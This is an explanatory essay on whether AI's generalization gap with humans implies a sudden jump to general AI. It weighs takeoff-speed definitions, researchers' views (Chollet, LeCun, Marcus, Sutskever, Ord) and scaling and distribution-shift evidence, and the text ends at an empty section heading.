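# Does AI's generalization gap imply a sudden jump to general AI?

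## The argument from a generalization gap to a sudden jump

Generalization is a machine learning system's ability to handle cases it did not learn from. Nearly all present AI systems learn from examples, so their usefulness depends on how well they handle situations that differ from those examples. Several researchers, including François Chollet, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, think AI systems generalize differently from people and less well, and that closing the gap will take a new idea about how machines learn. Others expect the gap to shrink steadily as developers build larger models, train them on more data and let them work longer on each problem.

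The disagreement bears on whether general AI would arrive suddenly or gradually. General AI here means AI that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can. If today's systems lack only a single idea, its discovery might bring general AI suddenly, but if many small improvements close the gap, people would see a series of increasingly capable systems first. The argument from a gap to a sudden arrival has several steps, and a person can accept the early ones and reject the later ones.

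### Learning to drive

A teenager learning to drive illustrates most of the terms. The lessons correspond to training, in which software adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) until the model's outputs fit a large body of examples. Driving afterwards on a street that no lesson covered is generalization. Another street in the same town on a dry afternoon is an easy case. Driving in snow for the first time is harder, as is driving in a country where traffic keeps to the other side. These cases are out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ systematically from the training data.

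Scale means the amount of training data, the number of parameters and the computation used in training. For the driver, increasing scale would mean more hours of lessons and a bigger brain. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses while it works on a task, like the minute a driver spends parked before a confusing junction, studying the signs.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, used the same example in a November 2025 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said a teenager can drive after about ten hours of practice, while AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Patel split the problem into two parts. The first is sample efficiency, the amount of skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience. The second is that people pick up what a teacher wants from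 conversation and demonstration, without the specially built exercises and automatic grading that models get. The ten-hour figure somewhat overstates how quickly the teenager learns, since it leaves out some sixteen years of looking at the world. Sutskever acknowledged this, saying he thought that at age five he could already recognize cars well enough for driving, and that evolution may have supplied part of the skill.

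### Two gaps with one name

Textbooks use "generalization gap" for something else. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* defines it as the difference between a model's fit on its training data and its fit on test data, which are examples held back from training. A large gap means the model has overfitted, learning the quirks of its training examples at the expense of the underlying pattern. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* explains that the standard setting assumes training and test data come from identical distributions. This is like testing a learner driver on new streets in the same town where they took their lessons.

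Suppose a driving system handles 98 percent of situations correctly on the streets it trained on and 97 percent on the town's other streets, so its textbook gap is one point. In snow, the system falls to 60 percent, while a human driver falls from 97 to 90. The generalization gap that matters here is the difference between how well people and AI systems handle situations unlike those they learned from, which in the snow is 30 points. An engineer could eliminate the textbook gap without narrowing this one.

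In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) review work from AI and cognitive science and find that the main mathematical theories of generalization apply when new data resemble the training data. No general guarantees exist for out-of-distribution data. They describe people as good at learning from few examples, recombining known parts, and coping with noise and changed conditions, while statistical learning systems can handle far more data, and more complex data. This comparison is qualitative and covers statistical learning as a class, so it doesn't measure the size of the gap in any particular system.

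### What counts as a jump

The research group AI Impacts measures how sudden a jump is in years of progress. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above its past trend. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that would have produced the same gain. If a test score rises 10 points a year and then gains 50 at once, the jump is five years. Computer chess had a jump of about five years in 2007.

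AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals, minus the years that passed. If a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, after growing by two units a year, and a new development now lifts it to 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. A field that stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once therefore has no discontinuity. AI Impacts reports only jumps of ten years or more, which would exclude the chess jump. It calls jumps of a hundred years or more "large" and those that clearly depart from an established trend "robust". AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events that each produced a robust jump of more than a century.

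AI Impacts also excludes measures that start from zero. The number of general AI systems will go from zero to one on a particular day even if progress is gradual, so we learn little from that change. A claim about a jump needs a measure with earlier values to compare against, such as a score on unfamiliar problems or the share of paid work that AI can do.

Two other patterns can look like a jump if not examined closely. A change of rate is a trend that becomes steeper without a jump in level. Fast continuous progress is rapid improvement that passes through the intermediate levels. The invented scores below start at 100, and all three departures from the old trend reach 200 in year five.

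| Year | Old trend | Jump in year 3 | Change of rate | Fast continuous progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 120 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 140 | 125 |
| 3 | 130 | 180 | 160 | 145 |
| 4 | 140 | 190 | 180 | 170 |
| 5 | 150 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

In the jump column, no system scores between 120 and 180, so anyone who planned to react at 150 would miss the chance. The columns can be hard to tell apart early on, because the first year of a steeper trend looks like a small jump. AI Impacts therefore waits for a second unusual gain in a row before treating the faster pace as the new trend.

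Continuous progress can still be uncomfortably fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but has no sudden steps. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

"Takeoff" is AI's transition from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they take, with decades or centuries for a slow one and minutes to days for a fast one. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based on economic growth instead, which Daniel Kokotajlo sets out for AI Impacts. By this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within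 a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the present rate, so even a "slow" takeoff would mean economic upheaval. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* also objects to the word "slow", because a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than an abrupt one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

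Kokotajlo applied the test to estimates of world output since prehistory and found two intervals that fail it, both before 3000 BC. One coincides with the beginning of agriculture. The figures for that period are sparse, and the doublings took 1,000 and 6,000 years, so they are weak precedents for a change within a year.

### The idea, the capability and the effect

Christiano's test applies to the economy, while the AI Impacts measure applies to whatever score one chooses. Neither tracks when someone has an idea. Progress can be sudden in ideas, in measured capability or in effects on the world while the other two change gradually, and a good deal of confusion about "sudden AI" comes from switching between the three.

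The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gained acceptance slowly after it was introduced. Sutskever told Patel that no experiment in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 64 graphics processors, and he agreed with Patel that the design became established only as researchers validated it with more and more compute.

A sudden jump in capability also need not produce a sudden jump in effect. Nuclear weapons brought a discontinuity in explosive power per unit of mass, but AI Impacts does not find an obvious discontinuity in their cost-effectiveness. Gradual improvement can also have a sudden effect, which AI Impacts illustrates with a boat that improves a little each year until, one year, it can reach the next island. Sutskever described a different mismatch in 2025, when he said that models did very well on hard tests while their economic impact lagged far behind.

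*A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a simple model to show how smooth progress in AI can produce an abrupt change in the economy. The model assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output stays flat, AI output rises over four years from about 1 percent of human output to 4, 11, 33 and then 100 percent. The whole economy grows by about 2 percent in the first of those years and 50 percent in the last, and it doubles in the year after. With a little growth in human output, the economy would also double over the four years before that, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the model would produce a fast takeoff, still without any break in the trend of AI output. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore doesn't prove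 that AI capability jumped.

### The five steps

With these distinctions in hand, the argument from the gap to the jump runs as follows.

1. There is a generalization gap between people and AI systems.
2. The gap is a difference of kind: more data, larger models and more compute would not close it with the present learning methods.
3. Closing it takes a new algorithmic idea, a change in how a system learns or reasons that nobody reaches by enlarging or tuning the existing method.
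4. The idea arrives whole, and not in small parts spread over years.
5. On its arrival, measured capability rises far above its past trend.

The first three steps describe what today's systems lack. The last two are claims about how discoveries happen and how quickly they produce results, and the weaknesses of present models provide very little evidence about either.

Suppose a machine needs a thousand times as much practice as a person to learn a new task, and no increase in scale changes this. Suppose researchers then find ten techniques, one a year, each of which halves the practice a machine still needs. Together they reduce it by a factor of 1,024, so the gap closes over a decade in which no single year stands out. The skeptics would have been right that the old methods could never close the gap, but step 4 would still be false.

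Even if the idea comes in one piece, it may have little effect at first, in which case step 5 fails. The first system built on it may be small and lack the years of tuning that went into its rivals, so it may trail them on the tests people watch. Scale may also have already provided much of the benefit the idea would bring. For example, a driving system that has practiced on nearly every kind of road gains less from being able to handle unfamiliar ones.

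Sutskever holds something close to the first three steps. He told Patel that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything, and that human learning points to "some machine learning principle" he preferred not to discuss. Yet he expects any powerful system to reach the public gradually and to learn its jobs through a period of trial and error. This doesn't rule out an earlier jump in capability inside the laboratory. He also thinks very rapid economic growth is possible once such systems are widely used.

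The case for steps 4 and 5 usually rests on simplicity. If intelligence is simple, people might find it in one or a few advances, and if it is also valuable, each advance should bring a huge gain. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things before and that discontinuities have remained rare. It would change its mind if there were strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple for an invention, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. The first condition would support step 4 and the second would support step 5, but AI Impacts thinks neither is met.

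Modest doubts about each of the five steps add up. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 33 percent chance. The total chance of a jump would be higher, because a jump could also happen without a difference of kind or a new idea.

One such argument compares people with their hominid relatives. If the main difference is brain size, then a bigger brain seems to bring a disproportionate gain in ability, and more hardware might do the same for machines using existing methods. AI Impacts answers that developers would have made such an easy improvement long before reaching general AI, unless the opportunity opened suddenly. Another argument is that an AI slightly worse than human workers might have little value and one slightly better might have a great deal, so steady progress past human level would have an abrupt effect.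 The reply is that human skill varies widely and machines overtake people in different tasks at different times, so AI would not pass all human workers at once.

AI might also speed up AI research, with each improvement making the next one easier. People often call this an intelligence explosion and picture it as the prime example of a sudden event. AI Impacts notes that it would strictly be fast continuous progress rather than a discontinuity, since each step would come only a little faster than the last. It might still be fast enough that people living through it could not tell the difference.

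## Why some researchers say the gap is a difference of kind

Steps 2 and 3 of the argument are that scale alone will not close the generalization gap and that someone must first find a new idea. Chollet, LeCun, Marcus and Sutskever all defend versions of these claims, but they disagree about what is missing. Chollet wants machines that write new programs for new problems, LeCun wants machines with a model of the physical world, and Marcus wants machines that manipulate symbols. Sutskever thinks the missing piece is a principle of learning, but he will not describe it in public.

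These researchers' arguments are about the AI systems that existed when they wrote. Developers have since changed how they build AI, so an argument that is right about the older design may not apply to the newer one. A typical language model in 2020 learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text and then answered each question in one pass. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a grader rewards successful attempts, and they let models write code, run it and check the result.

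### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) separates skill from intelligence. A chess program can beat every person at chess and do nothing else. He argues that with enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task they know in advance, so a high score is little evidence of how the system would handle a task nobody prepared it for. A person, by contrast, isn't born knowing chess, so one who plays well must have learned it with general abilities, which would be useful for other tasks too.

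Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for the system's priors (what it knows at the start), its experience, and how much the new situations differ from that experience. Suppose two systems with the same starting knowledge play 50 rounds of an unfamiliar card game, after which one wins 80 percent of its games and the other 55 percent. By this definition, the first is more intelligent, even if the second reaches the same level of skill after 50,000 rounds.

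Sutskever gave Patel a similar comparison between two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career. He thinks current models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers train them on every programming problem they can find and generate more.

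Chollet also ranks systems by how far they generalize. Local generalization means handling new cases of a familiar task, as when a program tells cats from dogs in photographs it has not seen. Broad generalization means handling a whole field of activity, as a household robot would if it could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalization means handling tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. In 2019 he placed machine learning at the local level and thought only living things had reached the extreme level.

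Machines could catch up with people's efficiency by degrees, so the efficiency gap doesn't establish a difference of kind. Chollet expects a limit because he thinks current neural networks are good at one type of abstraction and poor at another, and that reasoning about new problems needs both. In talks since 2024, he has described the first type as comparing things by overall similarity, as when we recognize a face in bad light. The second compares exact structures, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code do the same job on different data.

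His remedy is program search guided by deep learning. In the 2019 paper, he sketches how this would work on ARC, his test made of colored-grid puzzles. A solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids and must work out the rule. It would have a language of basic operations on grids, such as moving, counting or reflecting objects. It would generate programs that turn the example inputs into the right outputs, pick the most promising ones and run them on a new grid. The trouble is the number of possible programs, which is about 100 million billion for ten-step programs built from 50 operations. If a neural network could narrow each step to three plausible operations, about 59,000 programs would remain.

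Reasoning models already follow much of Chollet's recipe when they draft several programs, run them on the examples and keep one that works. Developers built these models by adding reinforcement learning and tools to language models. In 2019 Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique seemed able to approach ARC, but AI systems now come close to full marks on the original version. These methods could count as the new idea that step 3 requires, or as an extension of the old method. Sutskever told Patel that if someone finds a whole new way of training models, it is a little ambiguous whether to call that scaling or just a better use of compute. If the distinction is that unclear, step 3 is harder to test than it looks.

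A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. A slow learner could still learn to do most work if its developers can afford the practice. An employer who needs accounts kept doesn't care whether the system practiced on millions of sets of books first. But the slow learner would still fail at jobs too new or too rare to provide any practice, so the learning efficiency in Chollet's definition does matter for those jobs.

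Sutskever argues separately that people learn in a better way than AI models do. Evolution may have prepared us for seeing and walking, he says, but it cannot have prepared us for mathematics or programming, which people also learn quickly and reliably. He concludes that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

He also gave Patel some reasons for doubt. Neurons may do more computation than we think, in which case part of the gap is a shortage of compute. The missing part might also be a value function, which estimates partway through a task whether things are going well. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, while a model in ordinary reinforcement learning may take thousands of steps before it receives any score. But Sutskever said anything developers can do with a value function they can also do without one, only more slowly, which makes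 it a difference of degree. He thinks something more fundamental is missing, but he hasn't shared what it is, so nobody else can test his idea.

Sutskever suspects that some of the everyday failures he described arise because developers choose training tasks that resemble the public tests, which raises scores more than usefulness. His example was a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. Training on a wider range of tasks would address this without any new idea, although he thinks the narrow range does so much harm because models generalize poorly.

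### Outside the training data

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has made his case since the 1990s, and his simplest example appears in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. A small neural network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which all end in 0. It is then given an odd number, such as 1011. A person would copy it correctly, but the network typically produces 1010, however many even numbers it was trained on, because each output digit has its own connections and those for the last digit were never trained to produce a 1.

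The person is using a rule with a variable, roughly "output whatever comes in", and it works for digits the person has never seen in that position. Marcus proposes hybrids, which combine neural networks with symbolic parts that store such rules and apply them exactly.

In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord mathematically defines hyperpolation, a kind of generalization that is neither interpolation nor extrapolation. For example, a driving system might have records of braking distances at speeds from 20 to 60 miles per hour, all from dry roads. Predicting the distance at 40 is interpolation, because 40 lies between known speeds. Predicting it at 80 is extrapolation. Predicting it at 40 on ice is hyperpolation, because the road surface never varied in the records.

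The formal version uses weighted sums of the known points, with weights that add up to one. If weights between zero and one can produce the new point, it lies in the "convex hull" of the data and the task is interpolation. For example, a speed of 40 is half of 20 plus half of 60. If the point needs weights outside that range, it lies only in the larger "affine hull" and the task is extrapolation. A speed of 80, for instance, is 1.5 times 60 minus 0.5 times 20. If no weights can produce the point, the task is hyperpolation. An icy road is hyperpolation when all the known roads are dry, because any weighted sum of them is also dry. Marcus's odd numbers are too, because the known numbers all end in 0 and no weighted sum of those last digits is 1.

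Ord shows that it is sometimes possible to infer something about a direction in which the data never vary. One example is the curve cos(√(x² + 400)), which looks like a slightly irregular wave. The 400 is an arbitrary constant, and replacing it with y² gives cos(√(x² + y²)), the pattern of circular ripples around a dropped stone. The original curve is a straight cut through the ripples, 20 units from the center. Someone who sees only the cut can guess the whole pattern because it is simpler than the cut. Ord thinks AI models are bad at this kind of inference and that this limits their creativity.

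One piece of evidence he offered in 2024 was the apparent lack of new results in mathematics or science from large general-purpose models. AI systems have since produced new mathematical results, so this evidence no longer supports him, but the definition doesn't depend on it.

The common, looser version of this complaint, that neural networks only interpolate, is false in the strict sense of "interpolate". *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), which LeCun co-wrote, shows that as the number of dimensions grows, the chance that a new example falls inside the convex hull of the training data goes to zero unless the amount of data grows exponentially.

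A rough calculation shows why. With 1,000 training examples, a new example has a 99.8 percent chance of falling between the smallest and largest known values on any one dimension. A 100-by-100-pixel picture has 10,000 dimensions. If the pixels varied independently, the chance of falling within the known range on all of them would be about one in 500 million, and the chance of being inside the hull would be even smaller. Real pixels are not independent, but the paper finds the same decline in standard image collections. Networks that classify new pictures correctly therefore routinely do so outside the hull.

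This doesn't undermine Ord's distinction, because his boundary is the affine hull. But adding one icy road to the braking records would make the affine hull fill the whole plane. Predicting distances on ice would then count as extrapolation instead of hyperpolation, even though one record would hardly make the prediction reliable. Ord asks whether a few examples just off the line would help much. Training data from the internet include at least a few examples of almost everything, so the practical problem may usually be that there are too few of them, which is a matter of degree.

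Ord also describes AI systems that hyperpolate well. Some models turn a single photograph into a short video of what happens next, although a photograph contains no variation in time. They can do this because developers trained them on whole videos, each of which shows how a still picture continues. An existing training method produced the ability once developers changed the examples. Ord says that most systems learn a generalization, while these learn *to generalize*. He tentatively suggests that developers might do better to train specialized systems on examples of hyperpolation than to hope a general model will go beyond its data unaided.

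A present-day model with access to a programming language can do the task Marcus gave his network, copying any binary number, by writing a line of code. Marcus argued in 2025 that such tools vindicate him, because a language model that runs code is a hybrid with a symbolic part. He has a point, but if code tools are part of the missing idea, step 3 would be true and step 4 false, because the idea reached the public through a series of product releases, each somewhat better than the one before.

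### Predicting words and predicting the world

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist before becoming executive chairman of AMI Labs. His objection concerns what language models learn to predict. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun says he was surprised that simple prediction works so well for text. He had spent at least ten years trying it on video, hoping that a system that could predict the rest of a video would have to learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently.

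Video turned out to be much harder to predict than text. A language model chooses from a finite list of words and can give each one a probability, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. Even for a gray picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, the number of possible pictures has more than 24,000 digits. Most of the detail in a video is also unpredictable, like the exact movement of each leaf on a tree.

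LeCun proposes that machines predict less detail. The ideal gas law, for example, predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and amount, without using the positions of individual molecules. He wants machines to find such summaries for themselves, and his design for this is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns an observation into a compact representation. A second network predicts the representation of what comes next. Training compares this prediction with the actual representation, so the system can represent a tree without representing its leaves. The main difficulty is "collapse", in which the encoder gives the same output for everything, which makes prediction easy but useless. To prevent this, training must also make the representation keep as much information as possible.

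The purpose of a world model, in LeCun's sense, is planning. It takes the present state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state. A driver who meets an unfamiliar blocked road can imagine reversing, turning or waiting, and choose the action with the best predicted result. LeCun says a pure language model does no such search. It produces one word after another, and he has also argued that its small errors accumulate as it goes. Developers can pay experts to write good answers to common questions, but there are always many rarer questions that nobody covered, and on those a model that seemed brilliant can suddenly fail at something basic.

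Manyika pointed out that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a scoring method to select among them. LeCun agreed that this is a form of search and described such systems as "no longer pure LLMs" (large language models). In its strict form, his argument therefore applies to pure LLMs, a design that leading developers have already extended. He still considers the method primitive because it searches among strings of words rather than abstract representations. That may well be wasteful, but the waste matters less in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers easily. LeCun's case is stronger for robots that learn by trial and error, because their mistakes take time and break equipment.

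The video models that Ord describes also challenge LeCun's view. LeCun says cutting video into small squares and predicting the next frames doesn't work very well. Yet in Ord's examples, a train moves forward along its track, and cars on the two sides of a road move in their proper directions. Ord infers that such a system must have learned a lot about how solid objects turn and how people, animals and cars behave. But LeCun is asking for more than a plausible continuation of a few seconds. A planner has to know what would happen both if it braked and if it didn't. Experiments could test whether models trained on video learn this reliably enough to act on, and a good result would weaken his claim that they need a different architecture.

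### What they expect about speed

All four researchers accept the first three steps in some form. None predicts that the missing idea will bring a jump, but only LeCun clearly says it won't.

LeCun has consistently said that he expects AI to advance gradually. The Decoder's *Here's how we get to superhuman AI, according to Meta's Yann LeCun* reports that he expects several phases, beginning with systems that learn how the world works as baby animals do. The Independent's *‘Godfather of AI’ explains why today’s artificial intelligence ‘sucks’* reports that he expects human-level AI to arrive through many small changes. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* reproduces slides from a talk he gave at MIT, which include cat-level and dog-level AI. He told Manyika that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" are still necessary and that no small team working in secret will achieve them, because a problem this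 hard needs the whole scientific community.

The history he recounts partly supports him. He says a research idea can take five to thirty years to change an industry, and that deep learning was such a case. But he also recalls that within eighteen months of the first papers on deep learning for speech recognition, nearly every mobile speech system used a neural network. Years of slow work on an idea can end in rapid adoption. His argument from the number of breakthroughs is stronger than his argument from openness, but the last of several breakthroughs could still make the others useful.

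Chollet has argued against sudden AI for longer, but his target is the slightly different idea of an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he claims that science advances at a steady rate even though the number of scientists grows exponentially, because the important discoveries come first and the remaining ones get harder.

To illustrate this, he simulates a field with a fixed pool of discoveries, each of which has a random importance and takes a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive in turn, each with the same total effort to spend, and make the best set of discoveries still available. On average, the first contributes 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. He then assumes that a self-improving AI faces the same decline. If its first discovery is worth 100 points and each later one is worth half as much as the last, the total never reaches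 200. The gain in research speed is also limited, while the discoveries keep getting smaller, so progress slows toward zero.

Chollet considers the objection that a new paradigm opens a fresh pool of discoveries. He replies that the pool of paradigms is also finite, and that important ones also get harder to find. This reply applies directly to the missing idea, but the model behind it is weak. He chose the random distributions because he had no data, and he advised readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog". The three figures he gives don't show an exponential decline, since the second researcher contributes 61 percent less than the first and the third only 21 percent less than the second. In his simulation, the first researcher in a new field contributes more than the next two together. His model is therefore compatible with a large early gain from a new idea, and counts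 only against growth that keeps accelerating.

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet attributed the idea of an explosion to a misunderstanding of intelligence and of how self-improving systems behave. He made a more persuasive point in AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*. He said self-improvement is real, but speeding up one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Suppose a research project takes five months of thinking and five months of experiments. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster would cut the total from ten months to just over five, making the project only about twice as fast.

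Chollet's 2019 paper describes the history of AI as slow progress from local toward broader generalization. The closest his work comes to describing a sudden jump to general AI is a suggestion in the same paper that a program able to solve ARC as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He called this claim highly speculative and compared it with the failed hope that progress in chess would lead to broad abilities. Programs have since scored high on the original ARC without gaining this ability, so his caution was justified. In 2025 Chollet shortened his estimate of the time until general AI, but that doesn't imply it will arrive more suddenly.

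Sutskever is the most open to rapid change. He told Patel that present methods will go some distance and then "peter out", and that a system able to learn like a person is 5 to 20 years away. Patel suggested two ways such a system could quickly become far more capable than humans. It could do machine learning research and improve itself, or its copies could work in every kind of job and pool what they learn, which people cannot do. In reply, Sutskever discussed economic growth and said its speed was hard to predict. He expects several companies to build such systems at about the same time. A sudden advance in the laboratory would be compatible with both this and the gradual release he foresees.

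Marcus's 2020 essay *The Next Decade in AI* calls for hybrid architectures, large stores of knowledge, better reasoning and richer models of the world. Researchers could make progress on each separately, so his program fits gradual improvement more easily than a jump, although he doesn't present it as a forecast of how fast AI will improve.

Ord makes no forecast, but his discussion of evolution shows that crossing a difference of kind can be gradual. Three billion years ago all life was single-celled, and organisms did not vary at all in the directions that led to eyes, wings and brains. Evolution reached these through small changes to DNA, with the environment testing each result. Ord suspects that human creativity often works the same way, with one person taking a single step in a new direction and others testing it and going further. Someone can therefore believe that machines lack a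 dimension of ability and still expect them to gain it gradually.

| | Is the gap a difference of kind? | What is missing? | Does he expect a jump? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Yes, for deep learning alone | Program search guided by deep learning | No explosion; a slow climb so far |
| LeCun | Yes, for pure language models | World models, planning, prediction of abstract representations | No |
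| Marcus | Yes, for neural networks alone | Symbolic parts, stored knowledge, reasoning | No forecast of one |
| Sutskever | Probably | A learning principle he has not published | Gradual release, possibly very fast growth |
| Ord | Perhaps | The ability to hyperpolate | No forecast |

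## How generalization changes with data and model size

Researchers can test part of the claim that scale will not close the generalization gap by training models that differ only in size, or only in the amount of training data, and comparing their results on familiar and unfamiliar material. So far, average error has fallen very smoothly with scale, but individual abilities often don't follow the average, and some appear suddenly.

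### Scaling laws for prediction error

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average over the text. At a loss of 2, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14 percent, and at a loss of 1, about 37 percent.

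Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that loss follows a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the training compute, as long as the other two are not in short supply. For parameters, the law is

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

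where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant that depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. Doubling N multiplies the loss by about 0.95, whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion. The exponent is 0.095 for data and only 0.05 for compute, so halving the loss through compute alone would take about a million times as much of it. Progress along such a curve is smooth but gets expensive very quickly.

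This formula can't hold forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced a version with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. As *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains, E is the loss of an ideal model, which reflects how unpredictable the text itself is. The second term is the error from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the error from training on a limited sample. The formula helps developers divide compute between model size and data. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, outperformed one four times as large because its developers used the compute to train it on more text.

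These laws summarize measurements, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that why loss follows a power law remains unclear. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's predictions got worse the further it extrapolated in compute. A smooth curve over the measured range is good evidence about the next model, but weaker evidence about one trained with a thousand times more compute.

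A smooth fall in loss doesn't guarantee smooth gains on unfamiliar tasks either. The test text usually comes from the same source as the training text, so the law describes generalization to similar text, which is the easy kind. Averaging the loss over all tokens can also hide large changes. Suppose one token in a million depends on a certain kind of arithmetic, and a model's probability of getting it right jumps from 1 percent to 99 percent. The loss on that token falls by 4.6, but the average loss falls by less than 0.000005, too little to see on a graph.

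Kaplan and colleagues also took models trained only on web pages and tested them on other text, including books and Wikipedia. The loss on these sources fell in parallel with the loss on web pages but stayed higher by a roughly constant amount. Scale therefore improved performance on less familiar text without closing the gap, although Wikipedia is not a severe test for a model trained on the web.

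They also found that larger models reach a given loss after seeing less text. This suggests that at least part of the difference Sutskever describes between models and people is a matter of degree.

### Unfamiliar pictures

The best-controlled early studies of accuracy on out-of-distribution data, or under "distribution shift", used image classifiers. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 models in 213 test conditions. The models classified photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection. Some tests altered existing photographs, for example by adding fog, while others used new, unaltered ones. One set of new photographs, ImageNetV2, was collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible.

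Standard models all did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet test, while people do about equally well on both. This is a generalization gap between people and machines, even though the two tests differ only mildly. But models' accuracy on the original test almost perfectly predicted their accuracy on the new one. With the axes rescaled, the share of the variation explained by a straight line (r²) rounded to 1.00 for ImageNetV2. It was 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

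The line lets researchers separate two kinds of improvement. A model can get better at everything and move up the line, or it can do better on shifted data than its ordinary accuracy predicts, which Taori and colleagues call "effective robustness". A model that scores 67 percent when the line predicts 65 has an effective robustness of two points. Most techniques designed to make models robust produced no effective robustness on natural photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data, but the notable gains on new photographs were only about one to two points, and one model trained on 300 million images scored slightly below the line. Taori and colleagues concluded that progress would probably require new algorithmic ideas, which is close to step 3 of the argument.

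*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to more than 3,000 models and several other kinds of image. On CIFAR-10.2, a new version of the standard CIFAR-10 set of small pictures, 1,060 models fell along a line with an r² of 0.997. For satellite images from later years, with accuracy measured on the worst region, r² was 0.984 across 162 models. Varying the share of CIFAR-10 data used for training from 1 to 80 percent moved models along the line without changing it.

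The gap in percentage points can shrink even when the line stays fixed, because the line is straight only on a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent. Suppose a model with 90 percent ordinary accuracy scores 75 percent on shifted data. If the shift lowers accuracy by the same amount on the stretched scale at every level, a model with 99 percent ordinary accuracy scores about 96 percent on the shifted data. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 3, even though nobody has found a method that generalizes in a new way.

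Old methods such as nearest neighbors, which classifies a picture by finding the most similar training pictures, fell on the same line as modern neural networks. Deep learning was a new algorithmic idea that greatly improved image recognition, but on these tests it only moved models up the existing line. The idea that skeptics are waiting for would have to move models off that line.

The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data does not always hold. Miller and colleagues tested models that detect tumors in tissue samples on slides from a hospital not included in the training data. Models with 95 percent accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent on the new one, so accuracy on familiar hospitals poorly predicted accuracy on the new one.

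The choice of test questions can also create a sharp bend in the results. ImageNet-A contains photographs that one network, ResNet-50, misclassified. In Taori and colleagues' results, models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, while stronger models improved drastically as their ordinary accuracy rose. When test makers keep only the questions that current models fail, scores can stay low and then climb steeply, even if the models are improving steadily.

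### Language and reasoning

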